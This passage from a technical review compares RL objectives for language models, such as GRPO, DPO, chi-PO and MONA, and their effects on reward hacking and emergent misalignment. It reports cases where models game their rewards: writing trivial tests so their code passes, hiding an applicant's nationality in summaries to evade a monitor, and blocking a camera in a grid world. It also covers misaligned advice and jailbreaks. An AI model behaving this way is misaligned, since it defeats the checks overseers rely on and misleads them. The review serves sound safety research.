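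*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the middle layers of Qwen retrieve the memorised answers and that later layers adapt to use them. Its tests rely on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked. But the model could also have got these questions right because it had switched to a better method, so the tests assume part of what they are meant to establish.

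Contamination can explain why Qwen already had good answers to amplify, but not how random rewards amplified them. The arithmetic test is also an imperfect control, because its problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as in novelty, and the model may have no better habit to switch to on long calculations.

### Clipping and entropy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which is evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains. The clip was also active for no more than 0.2% of tokens.

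They supported this with a calculation that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because it compares the terms' sizes and ignores their directions. Under random rewards the larger term averages out to zero, while a small bias from clipping can accumulate. After $n$ updates, random steps of size 17 typically add up to $17\sqrt{n}$ and steps of size 1 in the same direction add up to $n$, so the two totals are equal after 289 updates. The original experiment made about 2,400 updates. The correction from clipping surely doesn't always point the same way, but its small size alone doesn't rule it out as a cause.

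Chen and colleagues found that, under random rewards, entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so the gains do not depend on the model becoming more confident.

The rise in entropy also shows that behaviour can change on average even when the expected gradient is zero. Probabilities are not a linear function of the model's parameters, so random steps in opposite directions don't cancel exactly. For a policy with two options, Chen and colleagues derived that small unclipped updates tend to lower entropy if both probabilities lie between about 0.18 and 0.82, and raise it if the policy is more lopsided.

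Their own explanation for the gains is the strength of the starting model. Suppose $c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Correct rewards would give those responses a certain amount of credit above the group average, and random rewards lose some of it. The expected loss is

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}.$$

When $c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the loss is $c(G-c)/G$. With 16 responses, that is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which are therefore more likely to improve. But $c(G-c)/G$ is also the total credit that correct rewards would have given, and random rewards lose all of it on average. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they would improve.

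In the experiments behind this explanation, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. With clipping, it also improved but did not collapse, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. Contamination may still be involved, since both the Llama base model and R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little.

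### Replications in 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems to avoid memorised answers. It tested OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then continued training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data. Shortly after that stage began, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

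So random rewards can produce large gains on new problems and outside the Qwen family, but not reliably. Across twelve checkpoints from the second stage, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues also trained two of these checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. One came from the end of general pretraining and the other from early in the second stage. The table shows accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points over 16 runs.

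| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy at start | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, whichever checkpoint had generated it. Both had the same number of correct responses rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference. The average gains are a fairer measure than the best runs, because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

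The prompt also matters. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues also cite Clay and colleagues (2026), who found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math on maths prompts but not on a broad set of chat prompts.

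These replies support a narrower claim than the original. Random rewards can produce real and sometimes large changes in behaviour, depending on how the starting model tends to respond to the training prompts. Clipping affects how those changes unfold, especially entropy and stability, but gains also occur without it. Memorised answers and low baselines inflated the best-known result but do not explain every later one. Nobody has yet explained why some runs drift towards better answers and others do not. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

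### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO's averaging is a clearer example than random rewards, because the reward is an ordinary check of the final answer and the mechanism is arithmetic. GRPO divides by the response's length, so each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.001 if it is 1,000.

Liu and colleagues point out that long wrong answers are therefore penalised less. Suppose a policy gives a short wrong answer and one ten times as long equally often. Training pushes down the log-probability of the short one ten times as hard, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. The bias is reversed for correct answers, because training pushes the short ones up harder. Both biases arise even though the reward doesn't favour either result.

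Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may have caused some of the well-known growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training. DeepSeek trained this reasoning model with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and many people took its increasingly long responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work.

The bias also appears in PPO implementations. The standard PPO formula sums over a response's tokens without dividing by their number, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same fixed length. Two labs can therefore both report using PPO while optimising different objectives. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), which proposes a different way of averaging for GRPO, concludes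 from recent studies that RLVR results depend heavily on such low-level choices as well as on the policy objective.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With this division, a lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each correct answer gets 1 when half of the answers are correct. Without it, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5.

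These figures might suggest that hard questions dominate training, but a hard question also has fewer correct answers to push up. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the total weight of a question that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$. With the division, and with rewards of 0 or 1, the weight is

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}.$$

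Without the division, the weight would be $p(1-p)$, which follows from maximising average accuracy. A question the policy gets right one time in eight would then count 44% as much as one it gets right half the time. The division raises this to 66%. It does the same for a question the policy gets right seven times in eight, so very easy questions gain influence along with very hard ones. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

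The change of weights changes the goal. If groups are large and we ignore clipping and the division by length, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions instead of the average of $p$. Going from 1% to 11% correct on a question then counts 2.4 times as much as going from 45% to 55%, although both add the same amount to average accuracy. A developer might well want to favour hard questions in this way, but the correctness check does not require it.

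### Removing both divisions

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using the same correctness reward, and found similar accuracy on five benchmarks. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly, but Dr. GRPO prevented runaway growth. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. The researchers saw a similar difference in length on a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra maths pretraining.

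This experiment is good evidence that the form of the objective can change behaviour on its own, because the reward, the training problems and the starting model were the same. The effect also appeared in the wrong answers, as expected from the arithmetic. The experiment does not separate the effect of dividing by length from that of dividing by the standard deviation, but dividing by length is much more likely to be the cause, because the standard deviation is the same for every response in a group. Responses still grew somewhat longer without either division, so longer reasoning was probably useful up to a point.

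Clipping can still undo part of the intended weighting after the divisions are removed. Without division by the standard deviation, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one in a group of eight, and 0.125 if seven of the eight are correct. The rare success should therefore get seven times the weight. But a fixed clipping range cuts off both at the same probability ratio, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this loses some of the gradient. It proposes setting the clipping range for each group according to how many of the answers are correct.

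## Does the objective affect how far a model exploits a flawed reward?

A reward signal is rarely an exact measure of what developers want, so a policy can score well in ways they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that it results from three things rather than from an algorithmic error: developers compress complex goals into a simple score, training strongly optimises that score, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. If they are right, the flaw in the reward is the root cause, but the objective may still affect how much harm the flaw does.

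### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and then used PPO to train a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, which they called *over-optimisation*.

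If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. Reducing $b$ by a quarter moves the peak to about 403. Larger proxies had the same $a$ and a smaller $b$, so the policy could move much further before quality fell.

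Gao and colleagues also kept the proxy the same and changed how they optimised it. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Even with $n = 1{,}000$, this gives a KL divergence of only 5.9. With PPO, the gold score both rose and fell at much larger KL divergences, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though PPO had a lower gold score at first and reached a higher peak.

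Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at the same KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies can still get worse as they fit the preference data more closely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC on the same preference pairs, with seven values of $\beta$ for each objective. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

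For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak regularisation, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Repeated training on the same pairs therefore can't explain the decline. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate well, so a developer could not have found the peak by watching them.

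The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. Its implicit reward also depended more on response length, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features of the preferred responses. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation, so length was not the only feature involved.

DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, but IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. This difference may not be due to the form of the loss, because the runs were compared at the same values of $\beta$ and not at equal KL divergence. In Rafailov and colleagues' formulation, IPO initially restrains the policy about as strongly as DPO with twice the $\beta$, so the IPO runs may have over-optimised less only because they stayed closer to the reference model. In the summarisation tests by Tang and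 colleagues, performance peaked at about the same level and the same KL divergence with all three losses. IPO may make it easier to find a setting that avoids over-optimisation without improving the best result.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty might fail even in theory. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. They ask how often the reference model produces responses with extremely high rewards. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

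If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can provably have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero. If true usefulness is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the reference model, because average usefulness can't rise much when the KL divergence is that small.

For example, suppose a policy copies the reference model except that it assigns a total probability of $10/t$ to responses with rewards above $t$. These responses add at least 10 to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence for two kinds of tail.

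| Reference model's chance of a reward above $t$ | KL if $t = 1{,}000$ | KL if $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can exploit the error once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behave like the reference model. Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because a large enough $t$ makes the penalty negligible for any $\beta$.

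The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues did not train any policies, but they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would wrongly score highly. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

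Light tails alone do not make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise true usefulness without limit if usefulness is unbounded and independent of the reward's error, and both are light-tailed. But Gao and colleagues found that too much optimisation reduced quality. The likely reason is that features that fool a reward model also tend to make responses worse, so error and usefulness are not independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

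Limiting the range of the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce a different flaw. For example, if developers limited the range of a stock-trading system's rewards, the system would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Adding a χ² penalty

In the heavy-tailed example with $t = 1{,}000$, the policy makes the extreme responses 10 million times as likely as before, yet its KL divergence is only 0.15. The KL penalty is so small because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty on the ratio itself, known as the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Apart from a constant, their objective is

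$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

In the example, the ratio averages about 100,000 over the policy's responses, so the new term would impose a very large penalty.

The substitution that produces the DPO loss also works here and gives a loss called χPO. It replaces each log-ratio $\log\rho$ in DPO with $\rho + \log\rho$ and limits the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' terms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as before. Adding the χ² term reduces that limit to on the order of 11 times.

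Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses, two of them rare. Suppose the dataset has ten pairs and neither rare response appears in it, which happens about 12% of the time. If the possible rewards differ only in which rare response is good, the labels can't show which reward is correct, and training may pick the wrong one. The last two columns give the resulting probabilities with $\beta = 0.1$.

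| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fairly good | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common, bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.30. Training with DPO lowers it to 0.03, while χPO raises it to 0.36 despite learning the same wrong reward. A higher $\beta$ would limit how far DPO exploits the wrong reward, but it would also keep the policy near the reference model, so the fairly good response would never get a probability above about 0.62. At the best $\beta$ for each, DPO reaches about 0.34 and χPO about 0.37. χPO's advantage is small here, but Huang and colleagues show that it grows in larger versions of the example, where the rare responses become rarer as the dataset grows.

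They also proved a general guarantee. With a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ preference pairs, χPO does nearly as well as any chosen target policy $\pi^*$, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ measures how well the reference model covers the target's responses, with higher values meaning worse coverage. A target that always gives the fairly good response has a $C$ of 2, and one that always gives the rare good response has a $C$ of 20, so matching the rare response takes about ten times as much data. Comparable guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy the model could represent, including bad ones.

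The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, that the policy can represent the optimum, and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can offer an equivalent guarantee when preferences don't follow any reward.

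In their only language model experiment, which they describe as preliminary, they trained Pythia-1B to summarise text. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
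| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

The best scores for χPO and DPO differ by much less than the margin of error. But χPO still works with settings that ruin DPO, which could be valuable when a developer has no reliable way to tell when quality has started to fall. The comparison at equal $\beta$ favours χPO, however, because its objective contains the KL penalty plus another penalty of similar strength. Part of its robustness may come just from stronger regularisation, which a developer could also get by raising DPO's $\beta$.

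### MONA and the time horizon

Penalties on the policy's distance from a reference model do not address how training assigns credit over time. In a task with several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards of all later steps. An early action can therefore earn credit by making a later reward easier to exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods choose the action at step $i$ to maximise

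$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\right], \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer judges the action without seeing its consequences.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan based on its summary alone. A monitoring model reduced the summary's reward by up to 1 if the summary referred to the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 if it matched the correct label and −1 otherwise. The researchers set the correct label to "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English applicant. A rule based on income and expenses matched only 70% of the labels, so the highest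 average reward without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

The table shows how much credit each method gives the summary, ignoring discounting and assuming that the decision makes the best use of it.

| Summary | Monitor's score | Decision reward | Credit, ordinary RL | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hints at nationality undetected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes nationality central | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

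Hiding a hint in the summary earns the model an extra 0.6 in reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but nothing extra under MONA, which doesn't use the reward for the decision to train the summary.

The results matched this prediction in five runs of each method. MONA's decisions scored about 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality. The monitor's penalties were below 0.002 for both methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning had taught its policy to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this policy's reward fell sharply, while the MONA policy's reward stayed about the same.

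In another task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote ten copies of a single trivial test. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

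### Was the reward really the same?

In the loan and programming tasks, both methods used the same scores for each step. MONA had no extra information, and it did not use the reward for the final step to train the model to write summaries or tests. This is strong evidence that the time horizon alone can determine whether a model learns a particular hack.

Evidence from a third task, a simple grid world, is less clean because MONA's approval contained information about good behaviour that the flawed reward lacked. An agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, with a small penalty for each step. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. MONA's approval came from the value function of a policy that already solved the task as intended.

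The grid world did help to show why MONA works. When the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop. The policy was already using the hack, so MONA must have changed which behaviour training reinforced, not just kept the policy from discovering the hack.

The loan experiment also shows that the content of the reward matters as well as the form of the objective. A short horizon was not enough to prevent exploitation when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. The policy again learned to hint at nationality, even though MONA still optimised one step at a time.

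One comparison found no difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce this coordination and MONA to prevent it. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes tried it, but they always settled into the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup, so the result is inconclusive.

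The monitor in the loan task also made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary policy still hid the information in its tone, probably because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the time horizon but weak evidence that penalties from a monitor teach models to hide their reasoning.

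### What a shorter horizon costs

How much capability MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. MONA struggles to learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move.

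The grid world gives some idea of this trade-off. As the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, and longer horizons made it block the camera more often. The loan task can't show the trade-off in the same way. MONA's average reward was as much as 0.6 lower there, but all of the lost reward came from using nationality, which the developers did not want.

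MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the right answers. A policy trained with a short horizon could also find a longer hack if each step happened to earn a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring. They designed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

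## Does the objective affect safety outside the training task?

Developers often train a finished model further on one kind of work, such as maths or legal questions. This can weaken the model's safeguards in unrelated conversations, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Most research on the problem has varied the data, but some studies have varied the loss, the source of the responses or the prompt.

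### Six objectives on harmless tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Objective Matters*. They trained five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on maths problems, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice, using six objectives: SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, conditional SFT, and inoculation prompting, which adds requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts. They measured how often five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded, and tested whether the models agreed with statements typical of narcissists, psychopaths and manipulators.

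They report that the objectives differed little in safety after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but sharply after 200,000 or more. After little training, the results clustered by model, but by 400,000 tokens they had begun to cluster by objective. They also report that SFT and DPO made models more vulnerable as training went on, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited the damage.

Their averages give this account little support. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the five kinds of jailbreak and all training budgets.

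| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional SFT | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

The margins of error are 1.0 to 1.6 points for maths and 1.7 to 1.9 for the other tasks. Outside maths, the intervals for all six objectives overlap. On maths, ORPO had the lowest rate, but the KL penalty had the highest, and its interval lies entirely above SFT's. An average can hide a difference that appears only at large budgets, but SFT's average is 3 points lower than the KL penalty's. It would be higher if the two had started level and SFT had then become more vulnerable. The paper's main graph of vulnerability against training budget covers only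 one of the five jailbreaks, which may explain some of the mismatch.

The KL penalty was also very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a KL divergence of 10 would change the loss by only 0.01. A run with such a small penalty should behave much like plain SFT, so the gap between the two may mostly reflect other sources of variation. The paper's formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would encourage the model to drift, and its DPO formula leaves out the reference model. These may be misprints, but they make it harder to know which objectives the researchers compared.

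ORPO's low rate on maths has at least two explanations besides the loss. One is the data, since DPO and ORPO used pairs of safe and unsafe responses and SFT did not. DPO is therefore the fairer comparison, and ORPO's rate was 2.3 points lower than DPO's on maths but within 0.6 points of it on the other three tasks. The other explanation is that ORPO may have changed the model less at the learning rate that all the objectives shared. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems and 8.7% of jailbreaks succeeded against it, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

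The objectives ranked differently on the personality tests. SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting made models agree more with the dark statements after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no significant change. When the training task was maths, the KL penalty was therefore the worst of the six objectives on jailbreaks but one of the two best on personality. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias changed little under most objectives. The study gives some reason to think that the objective affects safety, but not enough to call any of the six reliably safer.

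### Do refusals survive reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of earlier skills than SFT, and it might preserve refusals for the same reason. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that RLVR on maths and code maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful requests. They also offer a proof that if success and safety are independent under the starting model, the optimal policy is as safe on average as the starting model. The proof applies the formula for the RLHF optimum, using the chance of success of each way of answering as its reward.

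Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are safe. If safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often, half will still be safe at the optimum. If safe answers succeed 40% of the time and unsafe ones 80%, then with $\beta = 1$ the safe share falls to 40%.

The proof considers each prompt separately, which limits its value. A maths reward is the same for every response to a harmful request, so the optimum for that request is the starting policy. But developers worry that updates on maths prompts will change the answers to harmful requests through the network's shared parameters. The experiments are relevant to that worry, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the SFT models were two public reasoning models trained on different data from the RLVR runs.

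### Emergent misalignment under SFT and reinforcement learning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It is more severe than losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests, because the model offers harmful ideas that nobody asked for.

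In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) caused broad misalignment with both SFT and reinforcement learning. For SFT, they trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. For reinforcement learning, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They tested the models on 44 unrelated questions that might draw out malicious intent. After SFT on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

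The reinforcement learning result is more surprising because the grader supplied only a score, whereas SFT supplies thousands of complete bad answers, which might carry traces of a bad character. Wang and colleagues conclude that training can easily specify general misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Wang and colleagues also tested "helpful-only" versions of both models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With SFT, the helpful-only model became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, but with reinforcement learning, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in on-policy training, which is plausible because such training can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a malicious wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts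 and a helpful-only model does so 50 times. In reinforcement learning, the grader then has 50 times as many malicious answers to reward from the helpful-only model, whereas SFT trains both models on the same bad answers.

This would mean that earlier safety training protects somewhat against a bad reward but little against bad examples. The evidence is indirect, though. The SFT runs used GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning runs used o3-mini, so the model changed along with the method. For each reinforcement learning run, the researchers also picked the last checkpoint before the answers became too incoherent, so the runs may have differed in length.

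On-policy training doesn't protect a model when the source of the scores is itself misaligned. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a model misaligned and used it to teach an aligned copy on harmless prompts. They compared three methods:

- SFT on the teacher's responses.
- Off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those responses.
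- On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies only the probabilities of the tokens the student chose.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student under SFT and both kinds of distillation. The two kinds of distillation had similar effects, both stronger than that of SFT, which suggests that the teacher's detailed scores mattered more here than who wrote the responses. But the SFT data don't include the information in those scores, so the gap between SFT and distillation is partly due to a difference in the signal.

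Adding a term to the loss may prevent emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on flawed code with the SFT loss plus a DPO term at a tenth of the weight. A frozen copy of the model picked out unethical answers, which became the rejected responses. The model learned the coding task just as well and kept its alignment score, while SFT without rejected responses did not achieve this. The differences were small, however. Over five runs each, the average score was 91 out of 100 with the extra term and 85 with no protection. The frozen copy's judgements also added new information, so the benefit can't be attributed to the loss alone.

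### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also change the prompt before each training response without changing the responses or the loss. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

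The size of each update helps explain the result. SFT pushes a token's score up in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the model normally begins in Spanish with probability 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05. Capital letters are unlikely with or without the instruction, so the model still has to learn them.

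Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the method works because an instruction that makes a trait less surprising reduces how much training changes the model in general. In one test, they used an instruction that made sense only to a model that had learned an invented fact. The instruction worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause it, including the insecure-code dataset. The trained models showed far less general misalignment but still learned the narrow behaviour. A control instruction worded almost identically to a successful one, but without the mention of flawed code, had no such effect.

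Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the method for flawed training signals. They changed the instructions to match the signal, rather than trying to correct the signal as developers usually do. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer, using prompts that asked for this. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

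One suggested way to choose an inoculation instruction is to pick the one that draws out the most bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour had a correlation of at least 0.57 with how well the instruction worked. This measure did not help with Qwen-2-7B, a base model that did not follow the instructions. Small changes in wording can also matter. When the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked to.

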